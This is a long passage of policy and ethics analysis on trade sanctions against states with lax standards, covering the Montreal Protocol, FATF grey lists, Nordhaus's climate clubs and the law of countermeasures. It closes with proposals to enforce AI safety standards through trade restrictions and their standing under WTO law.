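Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The damage is the same wherever they are released. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and similar substances. They later added more substances and stricter limits.

UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the protocol's trade clauses, which required parties to ban imports of the first group of substances from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later paragraphs extended the bans to other groups. Parties also had to list products that contain the substances, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. For products made with the substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, the protocol required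 a ban or restriction only if the parties found one feasible.

Under the bans, a country that stays outside the treaty loses both its suppliers and its customers among the parties. The bans also discourage CFC makers from moving to a non-party and selling back to their old customers. To make it harder for non-parties to build their own industry, the treaty bars parties from giving new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports to them of equipment that would help produce the controlled substances. Equipment for recycling or destroying the substances is exempt.

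Paragraph 8 contains the exception that matters most for reciprocity. Parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the country fully complies with the protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself, and the country has supplied data to show this. To comply with Article 4, the country must also refuse to trade in the substances with other non-parties. The exception has come up in practice, since a decision on applying paragraph 8 to Colombia is listed alongside UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. An earlier version of the text, also published by UNEP, allowed only imports from the complying country, while the current version also allows exports to it.

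The parties therefore cannot use the ban to punish a country merely for refusing to sign. They hold outsiders to the limits they have accepted for themselves, so a government that objects to the treaty or its institutions can keep its trade by meeting those limits. If the importing state in the pump example followed this approach, it would have to admit pumps from any country that tested its factories adequately, whether or not that country had joined a treaty on testing.

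A state also cannot avoid the ban just by signing. Under paragraph 9, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance. A government that joined the original treaty but rejected a later amendment could therefore trade freely in the old substances and still face a ban on the new ones. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, so the trade clauses now matter mainly for amendments that some governments have not accepted.

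However, the protocol does not fully ensure that countries restricting trade comply with its limits themselves. Nothing in Article 4 suspends a party's duty to ban trade with non-parties when it exceeds its own limits. Under the procedure published by UNEP, a committee considers such a party's case and tries to reach an "amicable solution". The parties may then decide on further steps, including help for the country concerned. A party that exceeds the limits can thus expect more lenient treatment than a non-party that does the same.

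This difference in treatment is defensible, because parties have accepted a duty to report and a procedure for correcting failures, and immediate trade bans might drive some of them out. But it leaves poor countries with less choice about joining than they appear to have under paragraph 8. The protocol gives developing countries that join more time than rich ones to meet its limits. Paragraph 8 contains no such extension, so as worded it would require a poor non-party to meet the full limits at once to keep its trade.

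### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, uses peer reviews to judge whether countries meet its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its "grey list" names countries that have serious gaps but have promised to fix them. WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026) reports that the list fell from 22 countries to 18 on 30 October 2026, and that Monaco's two years on it had hurt business there. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that a grey listing does not oblige banks to make extra checks on every customer from the country. FATF also has a blacklist of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and calls for countermeasures against the first two.

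Critics have long complained that FATF is hard on emerging markets and lenient with its most powerful members, as BNN Bloomberg's *Dirty money watchdog signals greater scrutiny of wealthy nations* (2024) reports. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) accepted that low-income countries were over-represented and that more than half of the grey-listed countries were in Sub-Saharan Africa. FATF (2024) announced criteria under which reviewers now give priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors, and usually spare the least developed countries.

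The American case shows why the complaint persists. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found "serious gaps" in access to information about who owns American companies. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted more than 99 per cent of the entities previously required to report their owners, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026). FATF criticised this on 1 December 2026 and gave the United States three years to fix its main weaknesses, but it used enhanced follow-up, a procedure separate from the grey list. There is a case for this leniency, because the country scored well on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). But a gap that has lasted ten years and has widened would be a good test of whether FATF is willing to grey-list a powerful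 member.

### What ordinary laxity cases lack

The three regimes have features that are missing from the pump example and from the forced-labour duties.

| Case | Agreed minimum | Assessor | Main harm | Scope of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO standards | The FAA | Crashes that kill foreign passengers or people on the ground | New flights and codeshares |
| Ozone layer | Limits in the protocol | Meeting of the parties | More ultraviolet radiation everywhere | The substances and products containing them |
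| Money laundering | FATF recommendations | Reviewers from other countries | Criminal money in foreign banks | Financial dealings |
| Untested pump factory | None | The importing state | Lost sales, and perhaps a spill across the border | Pumps |
| Forced-labour duties of 2026 | None on import bans | USTR | Abuse of workers, and lost sales for American firms | Most goods |

An agreed minimum removes much of the dispute over the baseline. When the FAA says that Costa Rica inspects its airlines badly, it does not have to argue that Costa Rica should adopt American law. Agreement also weakens the objection that each state has the right to choose its own rules, at least when the objecting state helped set the standard.

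Someone has to assess whether a country meets the minimum, because governments will disagree about it. A meeting of all the parties to a treaty is less likely than a country's own regulator to favour that country's industry, though it may be slower and more political. The weakest point of the aviation regime is that the FAA decides alone, and this would be more troubling if the agency also wrote the standard.

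When a country's lax standards cause harm beyond its borders, other states have a reason to restrict trade with it, whether or not their producers have lost sales. An American passenger on a badly maintained foreign aircraft, for example, is in danger even if no American airline flies the route.

A restriction confined to the risky activity does less damage to people who have nothing to do with the problem. It is also harder to use as a pretext, since a government that mainly wants revenue has little to gain from banning CFCs. But it gives the restricting state little leverage if the lax country rarely trades in the thing that causes the harm. The FAA, for example, cannot put much pressure on a country whose airlines never fly to the United States. Similarly, banning a pump factory's exports would do nothing for the town downstream if the factory sells only at home.

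### Evidence from other treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed the research on whether treaties work. They found 224 quantitative studies among 24,096 records from 11 databases, as Hoffman explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

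Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that appeared able to improve these other treaties. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through long legal processes.

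This gives limited support to attaching penalties to safety standards. Governments that sign a trade treaty usually want the increase in trade it is meant to bring, so its success does not show that the threat of losing trade will make a government test factories when it would rather not. Enforcement is also a broad category. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a systematic review in this field, counts fines and public "naming and shaming" as enforcement, as well as legal penalties. And governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

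The sample is another limit, because researchers are unlikely to have picked the treaties they studied at random from the more than 250,000 that exist. An average result for environmental treaties is also weak evidence about one with unusual features, such as the Montreal Protocol. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, claims only that enforcement "could" make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

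Factors other than the trade bans also contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. The parties gave poor countries money and extra time to comply, and chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus used a model to examine what trade penalties might achieve on a problem where voluntary agreements had failed. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from the reason countries do too little about climate change when they act alone. Each country pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but receives only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of his model, a country that acts alone chooses a carbon price of

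*carbon price = country's share of world output × worldwide damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide.*

If a tonne of emissions does 25 dollars of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output sets a price of 2.50 dollars. Averaged over countries of realistic sizes, the price is about 12 per cent of the efficient level. Agreements without penalties do not help much, because each country gains by leaving and letting the others cut emissions. Nordhaus ran his larger model without penalties, starting with the original Kyoto Protocol members that had binding targets, and cooperation collapsed in every simulation.

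In his proposed club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. He illustrates the choice facing the United States when the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is 25 dollars and the tariff is 4 per cent:

| US gain or loss, billions of dollars a year | No tariff, stays out | No tariff, joins | 4% tariff, stays out | 4% tariff, joins |
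|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 |
| Climate damage avoided | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | −15.6 | 36.7 |
| Total | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.6 | 35.5 |

The United States is 8.2 billion dollars better off staying out if there is no tariff, but 44.1 billion better off joining if there is one. Of that 44.1 billion, 36.7 billion comes from taxing imports from countries still outside, since foreign sellers lower their prices and in effect pay part of the tariff. Even without that gain, joining would be better by 7.4 billion.

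The global results depend heavily on the carbon price. At 12.50 or 25 dollars a tonne, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent are enough to bring in nearly every region. At 50 dollars, a tariff of 5 per cent or more achieves over 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff does not bring in everyone, and lower tariffs achieve very little. A small penalty can support a modest standard but not a very demanding one, because the cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff to an outsider does not.

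Nordhaus deliberately gives up the close link between the restriction and the risky activity. He considers charges based on the carbon in imports, like the EU's, but finds they do little to make countries join. The United States, for example, exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a charge on exported power would hardly affect its coal plants. A tariff on all goods affects countries even if their emissions come mostly from producing for their own people. He also calculates that the penalty is proportionate to the harm. If the United States stayed out, its extra emissions would do about 16 billion dollars of damage a year to others, while a 2 per cent tariff would cost it about 10 billion.

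The club does well on own compliance, because a country can charge the tariff only if it meets the carbon price itself. It also satisfies equal exposure, since a member that left would face the same tariff. A country that joins escapes the whole tariff. But the same rules would affect countries differently. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the cases with a tariff, India in 53 per cent and South Africa, which depends heavily on coal, in 45 per cent. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose.

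The model's most doubtful assumption is that non-members do not retaliate. In the American example, with the other figures unchanged, staying out would be the better choice only if retaliation cost more than 44.1 billion dollars a year. That margin is large, but other countries may have smaller ones, and a new club would face many non-members at once. Even the EU's narrower carbon charge has led China to ask how it might respond.

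Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to let members charge the tariff and to bar non-members from retaliating. This is a weak answer because the countries most likely to retaliate would have little reason to accept the amendment. He also warns against extending the method to "every worthy initiative", and calls his results an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal.

Economists have since suggested a tiered club that could work with few members. Countries in the first tier would threaten tariffs to make other countries charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. This goes further than requiring countries to meet the standard they enforce, because those in the first tier would usually meet a higher standard than they demanded of others. The plan would still depend on the other countries deciding that compliance would cost less than a trade war.

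## Does it matter that every state could do the same?

A government that subsidises its exporters or neglects its factories can tell its critics that they are free to do the same. In full, this argument from equal availability goes as follows:

1. Every state can subsidise its exporters or relax its rules.
2. An option that every state has gives none of them an unfair advantage.
3. A state may complain about another's policy, or punish it, only if the policy gives the other state an unfair advantage.
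4. Therefore no state may complain about another's subsidies or lax rules, or punish them.

The first premise is only partly true, and the other two are false.

Miller (2010), in *Fair trade*, describes a similar idea, that two parties trade fairly when the terms are the same for both. If one state charges no tariff on the other's goods, the other must charge none either, and the same goes for import quotas and export subsidies. But this standard applies to the policies states actually have, so trade can fail it even when the same policies are equally available to both. If one state pays its pump makers 10 dollars for each exported pump and the other pays nothing, the terms differ, even though the second state is free to start paying. Miller also thinks fair trade has several dimensions, which can conflict.

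### Who can use the option

A state that pays a subsidy of 10 dollars on each of 100,000 pumps a year needs a million dollars, which a poor government may not have. Any state can stop testing factories, and doing so saves the inspectors' salaries. The first premise, that every state could do the same, is therefore nearly true of lax regulation but often false of subsidies. This difference does not seem to explain why trade law tolerates lax regulation and bans export subsidies, because the ban also applies between rich states, which can easily match each other's subsidies.

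Deregulation is also more useful to some states than to others. Suppose the untested factory stands upstream of the border, while every river in the importing state flows straight to the sea. Both states can stop testing, but only the upstream state can shift the harm from accidents onto its neighbour.

In *Fair Trade, Formal Equality, and Preferential Treatment*, Christensen makes a related objection to identical trade rules for all countries. Treating like cases alike requires deciding which differences matter, and rich countries that favour identical rules assume that wealth does not. Christensen thinks it does, because poor countries have weaker safety nets for workers who lose their jobs to imports, usually need more administrative reform, and may have to pay for compliance with money meant for development.

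### A subsidy game

A simple model shows what is wrong with the second premise. Two states each have one pump maker, and both firms sell only to a third country. A pump costs 88 dollars to make. If the firms together sell *Q* thousand pumps a year, the price is 100 − *Q* dollars. Each firm chooses the most profitable quantity, given what the other sells. If the states pay subsidies of *s*₁ and *s*₂ dollars a pump, the first firm sells

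*(12 + 2s₁ − s₂) / 3 thousand pumps.*

Without subsidies, each firm sells 4,000 pumps at 92 dollars and makes a profit of 16,000 dollars. If only the first state pays 3 dollars a pump, its firm sells 6,000 pumps, its rival sells 3,000, and the price falls to 91 dollars. The subsidised firm earns 36,000 dollars, of which taxpayers have provided 18,000, so the state as a whole gains 18,000. The table gives each state's yearly gain, with the first state's figure first:

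| | Second state pays nothing | Second state subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| First state pays nothing | $16,000 and $16,000 | $9,000 and $18,000 |
| First state subsidises | $18,000 and $9,000 | $10,000 and $10,000 |

Each state does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. But when both subsidise, each gains only 10,000 dollars instead of 16,000. Both therefore have good reason to want the subsidies to stop, even though neither has an advantage over the other.

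The fact that every state could subsidise is therefore an argument for a mutual ban. It cannot excuse a state that breaks the ban, because the states knew it when they agreed not to subsidise. Canada lost in the aircraft dispute even though it had a better excuse, since it was matching an actual offer.

The model does not show whether the ban is good for the world. When both states subsidise, the price falls to 90 dollars and buyers gain 18,000 dollars a year, more than the 12,000 the two states lose. But a small pump maker in a fourth country also gets 2 dollars less for each pump. Its government did not offer a subsidy and may not be able to afford one.

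The model can also describe a contest in lax rules. Suppose that 3 dollars of the cost of each pump pays for safety tests, and that either state may stop requiring them. Its firm then saves 3 dollars a pump at no cost to taxpayers, but there are more accidents. The outcome depends on how much those accidents cost the state:

- Below 1.80 dollars a pump, both states are better off if neither requires tests.
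- Between 1.80 and 3.20 dollars, each state has a reason to drop the tests, but both end up worse off if they do. At 3 dollars the gains are exactly those in the table.
- Above about 3.33 dollars, neither state gains by dropping the tests, whatever the other does.

A government has its own reason to keep its standards when lowering them would do enough harm at home. States will therefore not necessarily compete to lower their standards just because they all can.

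Now suppose both factories stand on rivers that carry any spill into other countries. Neither state pays for the accidents, so each counts only its firm's profit, which is 16,000 dollars if both require tests and 25,000 if neither does. The states no longer have a reason to agree on a ban. Each could truthfully say it treats the other fairly, while the towns downstream suffer the damage.

The third premise is false because it assumes that only a competitor can complain, and only about an unfair advantage. The people downstream do not compete with the factory and never agreed to the risk. It does not help them that their own government could let its factories poison someone else.

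### If every state could punish laxity

If every state can punish lax standards, those that do so could also be punished themselves, because no country has the strictest rules on everything. A country may test its factories carefully but allow pesticides that its neighbour bans.

In July 2026 the United States put duties on 60 economies. Suppose that each of these 61 is laxer than each of the others in at least one field. If a state could punish any other whose rules were weaker than its own, each could sanction the other 60, for a total of 3,660 possible sanctions. A state could escape them only by adopting the strictest rule in every field.

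This is a decisive objection to a general right to impose sanctions that uses each state's own law as the baseline. Limiting the right to sanctions against states that are laxer overall would require a common scale for weighing a missing factory test against a permitted pesticide, and there is none. Limiting it to serious laxity helps only if states agree on what is serious, since otherwise each would set the threshold just below its own standard.

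An agreed minimum largely solves this problem. If the 61 economies set one for factory tests, a state that met it would be safe from sanctions over those tests, however strict the others later became. A state below the minimum would know what it had to do to avoid sanctions.

The weakness of this solution is that a state can refuse to agree to any minimum, and the laxest states may be the most likely to refuse. When lax standards harm only foreign competitors, other states should probably accept the refusal, because they have no better claim to set the standard. When lax standards cause cross-border harm, a refusal should count for less. The parties to the Montreal Protocol already restrict trade with non-parties that do not meet the limits the parties have accepted. If a spill poisons the town's drinking water, the water's condition before the spill provides a baseline that does not depend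 on either country's law.

### Oppression, subsidies and the gains from trade

Sometimes a state could copy another's low standards only by doing something wrong. In *Fairness in trade I*, Risse (2007) argues that the oppressed people of one country have a complaint in fairness against another country that trades with it. He also defends the pauper-labour argument, which holds that industries in the second country may insist on their government's help against goods that are cheap because of oppression or lower social standards.

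Pointing out that every state could do the same is a poor reply to this argument. The importing state could also jail union organisers, but that is no reason for its pump makers to accept losing sales to a country that does.

Economists usually object that low wages mostly reflect low productivity, and that the importing country gains from cheaper goods. This is a good answer when costs are low because a country is poor, but much weaker when its government keeps wages down by force. But Risse's question covers lower social standards as well as oppression, and lower standards may be a reasonable choice for a poor country. The pump maker's claim is also against its own government, which could help it without punishing anyone abroad. *Risse on Justice in Trade* (2014), a commentary on a later version of the theory, makes the opposite objection, that his account is too minimal to cover all legitimate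 concerns about trade.

Risse also holds that a state can have a fairness complaint when another state's subsidies lower world prices. In *Fairness in trade II*, Kurjanska and Risse (2008) compare farm subsidies in rich countries with Fair Trade, in which shoppers pay extra for goods such as coffee to support growers in poor countries. Many people approve of Fair Trade and condemn the subsidies, although both keep producers in business when the market would not.

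Kurjanska and Risse find the same two kinds of argument for export subsidies and Fair Trade. The first is that producers may have a claim to support, from their fellow citizens in the case of subsidies and from consumers in the case of Fair Trade. The second is that the people who pay may be entitled to spend their money on things they value. *Fairness, Export Subsidies, and the Fair Trade Movement* (2006), an earlier version of the study, calls this picture more differentiated than the common view.

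The second argument partly resembles equal availability, since any country may decide that it values its farms. But a country's right to spend money does not include a right to harm others by spending it. A country that values its farms can pay farmers to keep working the land without paying them to export, which lowers the price that farmers elsewhere receive.

The philosopher Aaron James judges fairness by how much countries gain from trade, not by what they are free to do. According to *Egalitarian Trade Justice*, an article about his theory, James sees trade as cooperation between countries for their mutual benefit. They create the gains together, so he thinks they should normally share them equally. He allows poor countries to gain more, for example through exemptions from some rules on patents or competition. He also allows gains to vary with endowments that trade did not create, such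 as population and natural resources.

On this view, an equal right to subsidise would not make trade fair if rich states used it to take most of the gains. The theory is harder to apply to lax rules. A country that has never tested its factories might call its low costs an endowment. That claim would be less convincing if the country had repealed a testing law to win export orders.

The article objects that James's own premises support more equality than he accepts. Suppose trade produces 12 units of gain, and two poor countries and two rich ones get 3 each. If the poor countries had earned 4 each in the market, James would let them keep it. The article asks why the rich countries should not then each transfer one unit to a poor one. A more practical difficulty for trade sanctions is that nobody can easily measure what a country gains from trade, let alone how much of that gain comes from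 a missing safety law.

### Choices at home and measures aimed at outsiders

Suttle's distinction between domestic measures and those aimed at foreign commerce best explains why trade law treats the two foreign pump makers differently. He classifies a measure by what it requires, what goal it serves and how it is supposed to achieve that goal. An export subsidy works by changing trade, and would be pointless without trade. A state that requires no factory tests may only want to spare its firms the expense, and could have the same policy if it traded with nobody. In that case, the foreign pump maker's lost sales are a side effect of the policy.

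Suttle bases the moral difference on the idea that using people for a purpose they do not share is harder to justify than disregarding them. So self-government can justify a domestic choice, but not a measure that works through its effects on outsiders. To be justified, such a measure usually has to improve the opportunities of people who are worse off by global standards.

Given this distinction, the lax state owes the foreign pump maker little justification for its general lack of tests. If it suspended tests only in factories that export, the policy would be in the same category as export subsidies. The importing state's sanction is also aimed at outsiders, so a rich state cannot justify it by pointing to its own firms' profits when the sanction harms poorer workers abroad.

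Suttle accepts that preventing physical harm across a border may justify coercing outsiders. He prefers to express this in terms of equality or self-determination, because those terms make clear that outsiders have the same claim to protection from the coercing state's pollution.

The main objection is that the pump maker loses the same sale either way, and Suttle agrees that the effects can be identical. Governments also often have mixed aims, and may repeal a testing law both to help small firms and to increase exports. Suttle would look for the best interpretation of the policy in light of the country's public values, rather than for its legislators' private motives, but a government with lax standards could usually offer a respectable interpretation.

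Suttle (2021), in *On Trade Justice, Power and Institutions*, argues that the laws of individual states affect foreign traders more than the WTO does. He gives the example of Scottish fishers, who were hurt after Brexit by EU import rules that no international agreement required or prohibited. The United Kingdom could write its own import rules, but that would not help fishers whose main export market is the EU.

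Christian Barry and Sanjay Reddy argued for linking trade to labour standards in a 2008 book. Under their proposal, states would agree on the link instead of having it imposed on them. It would operate through transparent rules, allow for each country's level of development and require rich countries to share the cost of better standards. This would avoid every state sanctioning every other. The usual objection is that higher labour costs may push workers out of export factories and into worse jobs. Cost-sharing could prevent this, but only if rich countries paid their share.

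### Reciprocity in the law of state responsibility

General international law on how a state may respond to another's wrongs treats three things quite differently: the state's own compliance, its equal exposure to the same response, and compliance that depends on what others do. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body that helps codify international law, set out the rules on countermeasures in a commentary. A state may take countermeasures only if another state has broken an obligation and injured it. Their aim must be to make that state stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The injured state must normally ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate first, and it must end the countermeasures once the other complies. If a special regime such as the WTO's requires authorisation, that requirement prevails.

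Weak regulation does not by itself break an obligation, so this law gives the importing state no general right to punish the lax state for it. The importing state can still respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks none of its own obligations. For example, it could stop voluntary aid to the lax state because of the missing factory tests. A duty above its tariff ceiling would not qualify as retorsion.

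The conditions for countermeasures do not require the injured state to have kept the same rule itself. This seems right, because otherwise two states that had both broken a rule would have no way to make each other comply. But if the injured state has also wronged the other, it may face countermeasures in return. Lawyers sometimes argue that a state must come to court with "clean hands", mainly to stop a court from hearing its claim. *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* leaves this doctrine out of its list of circumstances that can excuse a breach.

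A state takes countermeasures "at its peril", because if it is mistaken in thinking that the other state broke an obligation, its countermeasures are themselves wrongful and it is responsible for them. The same rules apply to every state, though the International Law Commission acknowledges that inequalities between states make abuse more likely.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. When Hungary refused to complete a joint project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken their treaty but held that the diversion was disproportionate, because Hungary still had a right to a fair share of the river's resources.

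The excuse for a countermeasure applies only against the state that committed the wrong. A third state can complain if the measure also breaks an obligation owed to it, but not if it merely loses business as an indirect result.

Some obligations depend on each other, like payment and delivery in a sale. The commission regarded the right to withhold one's own performance as a feature of certain mutual obligations, not a general excuse. Treaty law separately allows states to suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach.

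A countermeasure does not have to suspend the same obligation that the other state broke. As the International Law Commission points out, if states could respond only in kind, a government that committed outrages would have an advantage over one unwilling to do the same. Responding in kind is also unlikely to work for human rights, since mistreating one's own people puts little pressure on a foreign government.

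Conditional compliance therefore suits tariff cuts and subsidy bans better than safety rules. An importing state can respond to a foreign tariff increase by raising its own tariff, which puts pressure on the foreign state's exporters. But if it stopped testing its factories because a foreign state had done so, it would mainly endanger its own workers.

The cases differ in how far they satisfy each condition:

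| Case | Must the target have broken an agreed duty? | Must the acting state comply itself? | Equal exposure? | Conditional compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Canada's aircraft countermeasures | Yes | No | Yes | Only with WTO permission |
| USMCA factory mechanism | Yes, at the factory | No | No | No |
| EU–UK rebalancing | No | Not expressly | Yes | In effect |
| US shrimp ban | No | Yes | Yes, in law | No |
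| EU carbon charge | No | Yes, through the formula | Yes, in law | No |
| US forced-labour duties | No | No, though the US has an import ban | No | No |
| US aviation ratings | It must miss an agreed minimum | No | In form | No |
| Montreal Protocol trade bans | No | Expected, but weakly enforced | Partly | No |
| Money-laundering lists | It must miss agreed recommendations | No | Doubtful in practice | No |

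Requiring a state to meet the standard it enforces is most useful as a safeguard when the state acts on its own judgement, as with shrimp and carbon, because it makes protectionism more costly. It matters less when an independent body has already found a breach, as in the aircraft dispute. The forced-labour duties have neither safeguard.

### Hypocrisy

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in a 2006 essay that people who have done the same wrong, or helped to bring it about, may lose the standing to condemn it, even though the act is still wrong. If the importing state let half its own factories skip their tests, the lax state could reasonably tell it not to lecture others.

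A hypocritical state may lack standing to blame another state, but it can still have the right to use countermeasures, because they are meant to make the other state comply, not to condemn it. Similarly, a landlord who is behind on his own mortgage may still sue a tenant for unpaid rent. The people a countermeasure protects may also have done nothing wrong. The residents of the town downstream need clean water, and they should not lose their government's protection because it has neglected factories elsewhere.

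Hypocrisy matters more when a state justifies a sanction partly by condemning the conduct it targets. A state that restricts imports to protect public morals has to show that it sincerely holds the moral view behind the restriction. If it tolerates the same conduct at home, people have good reason to doubt its sincerity and to suspect that it wants to protect its own industry. A state that enforces an agreed minimum relies much less on its own moral authority.

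Cohen also holds that an argument can lose its force when the person making it is responsible for making one of its premises true. Christensen uses this idea to identify a less obvious form of bad faith in rich countries that object that special treatment for poor countries weakens the poor countries' bargaining position. It weakens their position partly because rich countries respond with high tariffs on textiles and farm goods, so rich countries cannot raise this objection without justifying the tariffs.

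A common argument for sanctions on lax states is that competition will otherwise force the importing state to lower its own standards. For example, a state may say that it will have to repeal its law on testing pumps unless it can put a duty on untested ones. This prediction may be correct, and other countries may prefer the duty to the repeal. But repeal would still be the state's own decision. It could keep the tests and compensate its pump makers instead, so it would have to explain why it would rather endanger its own workers.

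## Trade restrictions on jurisdictions with lax AI safety rules

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules to avoid falling behind each other. Such rules might require a developer to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to protect the model from theft. A developer in a country without such rules saves money and can release its model sooner.

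Lax AI rules can also cause cross-border harm. People anywhere can use a model over the internet, and criminals could use one to design a weapon and release it far from the country where the model was trained. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives this as one of three reasons researchers recommend international agreements. The others are that competition may lead states to neglect safety, and that checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

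### The certification proposal

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using trade to enforce AI safety standards. Their plan covers civilian AI, which is everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as military or intelligence work. It concentrates on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The plan has five steps:

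1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. Governments create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards.
3. The organization certifies a jurisdiction if its law contains the standards and its regulators can enforce them.
4. Participating states refuse AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified jurisdiction.
5. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified jurisdictions.

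If a firm in a certified state built a medical app on a model trained by a developer in an uncertified state, other participating states would refuse the app.

The standards could require a government to license the largest models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. Trager and colleagues suggest covering data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips and models trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm.

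The organization would certify states and leave national regulators to deal with developers. This is meant to keep foreign inspectors away from commercial secrets and to let regulators respond quickly to violations.

In a stronger version, a state must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually prefer to let someone else punish a violator, because they lose trade by doing it themselves. Under this version, a state that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. Members could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

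Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to negotiate and could collapse if an important state left. If a country that buys 40 per cent of the other members' AI exports gave up its certificate, each remaining member would have to stop trading AI with it or lose its own certificate. Some might leave too, and each departure would make membership less valuable to the rest.

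### The proposal under trade law

In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. They assume that this law applies to AI, which they call debatable. They rely on GATT's exceptions for protecting life, health and national security, and similar exceptions in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). They also say the restrictions would be legitimate under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product requirements and favours international standards.

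Chips are goods, but much AI is sold as a service. When a customer queries a model on a foreign server, nothing passes through customs. The Subsidies Agreement covers only goods, so it would not allow a countervailing duty on chatbot subscriptions even if a foreign government paid the developer to export them. Lax AI rules would also be hard to challenge as a subsidy because the government has made no financial contribution.

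The agreement on technical barriers also covers only goods, such as a car or robot that contains AI. An agreed safety standard would help considerably for these products, because the agreement presumes that a regulation based on an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But a standard-setting body counts as international only if it is open to at least all WTO members, so a standard written by a closed club would not qualify.

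For services, a state promises market access only in the sectors it has listed, so a ban on foreign AI might not break a promise, though an old promise can cover a new technology. In Antigua's case over online gambling, the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised access to its gambling market, although the United States said it had never meant to. The Appellate Body accepted that a ban on remote betting could be necessary to protect public morals, but the defence failed because the United States had not shown that the ban also applied to American firms taking remote bets on horse races. A state that banned untested foreign models while its own developers skipped the tests would have the same problem.

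A state that relied on the exception for life or health would also have to show that its restriction was necessary. Trager and colleagues draw a four-part test from earlier WTO cases:

- how important the protected interest is,
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it,
- how much the measure restricts trade, and
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They think the risks from AI clearly satisfy the first part. They expect the restrictions to pass overall if the restrictions follow agreed standards and effectively reduce those risks, but effectiveness is the most doubtful point.

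An import ban can keep an unsafe model out of hospitals and offices in the importing state. It does not stop a criminal abroad from using the model against people in that state, and it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download. Withholding chips addresses the danger more directly, since a country without enough of them will struggle to train large models. The Montreal Protocol similarly limits exports of equipment for making ozone-destroying chemicals.

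A less restrictive alternative would be to test each model and admit those that pass, whatever country they come from. A careful developer in an uncertified state could then keep its customers, as shrimp trawlers with turtle excluder devices eventually could. The best objection is that tests of finished models are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. The wording of a prompt can significantly change the result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. A regulator may therefore need to supervise development itself, as aviation authorities supervise maintenance. But a certifying organization would depend partly on the same immature tests.

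The importing state would have to produce evidence of the risk, though the Appellate Body held in a 2001 case about asbestos that a state does not have to quantify a risk to health. However, asbestos had already killed many people. A state would have a weaker case if it banned all AI from a country because one of that country's models might someday cause a disaster than if a model had already harmed its citizens.

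The wording of the security exceptions suggests that each state may judge for itself what its security requires, but WTO panels have not left that judgment entirely to states. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether one of the listed circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations, existed. Russia won because the panel found such an emergency. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States blocked the rulings by appealing.

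The exception fits a ban on selling chips to a hostile army fairly well, but it is an awkward basis for a plan limited to civilian AI, which could exclude a friendly country's products merely because its regulator is weak.

### A 50-million-dollar saving and a 500-million-dollar risk

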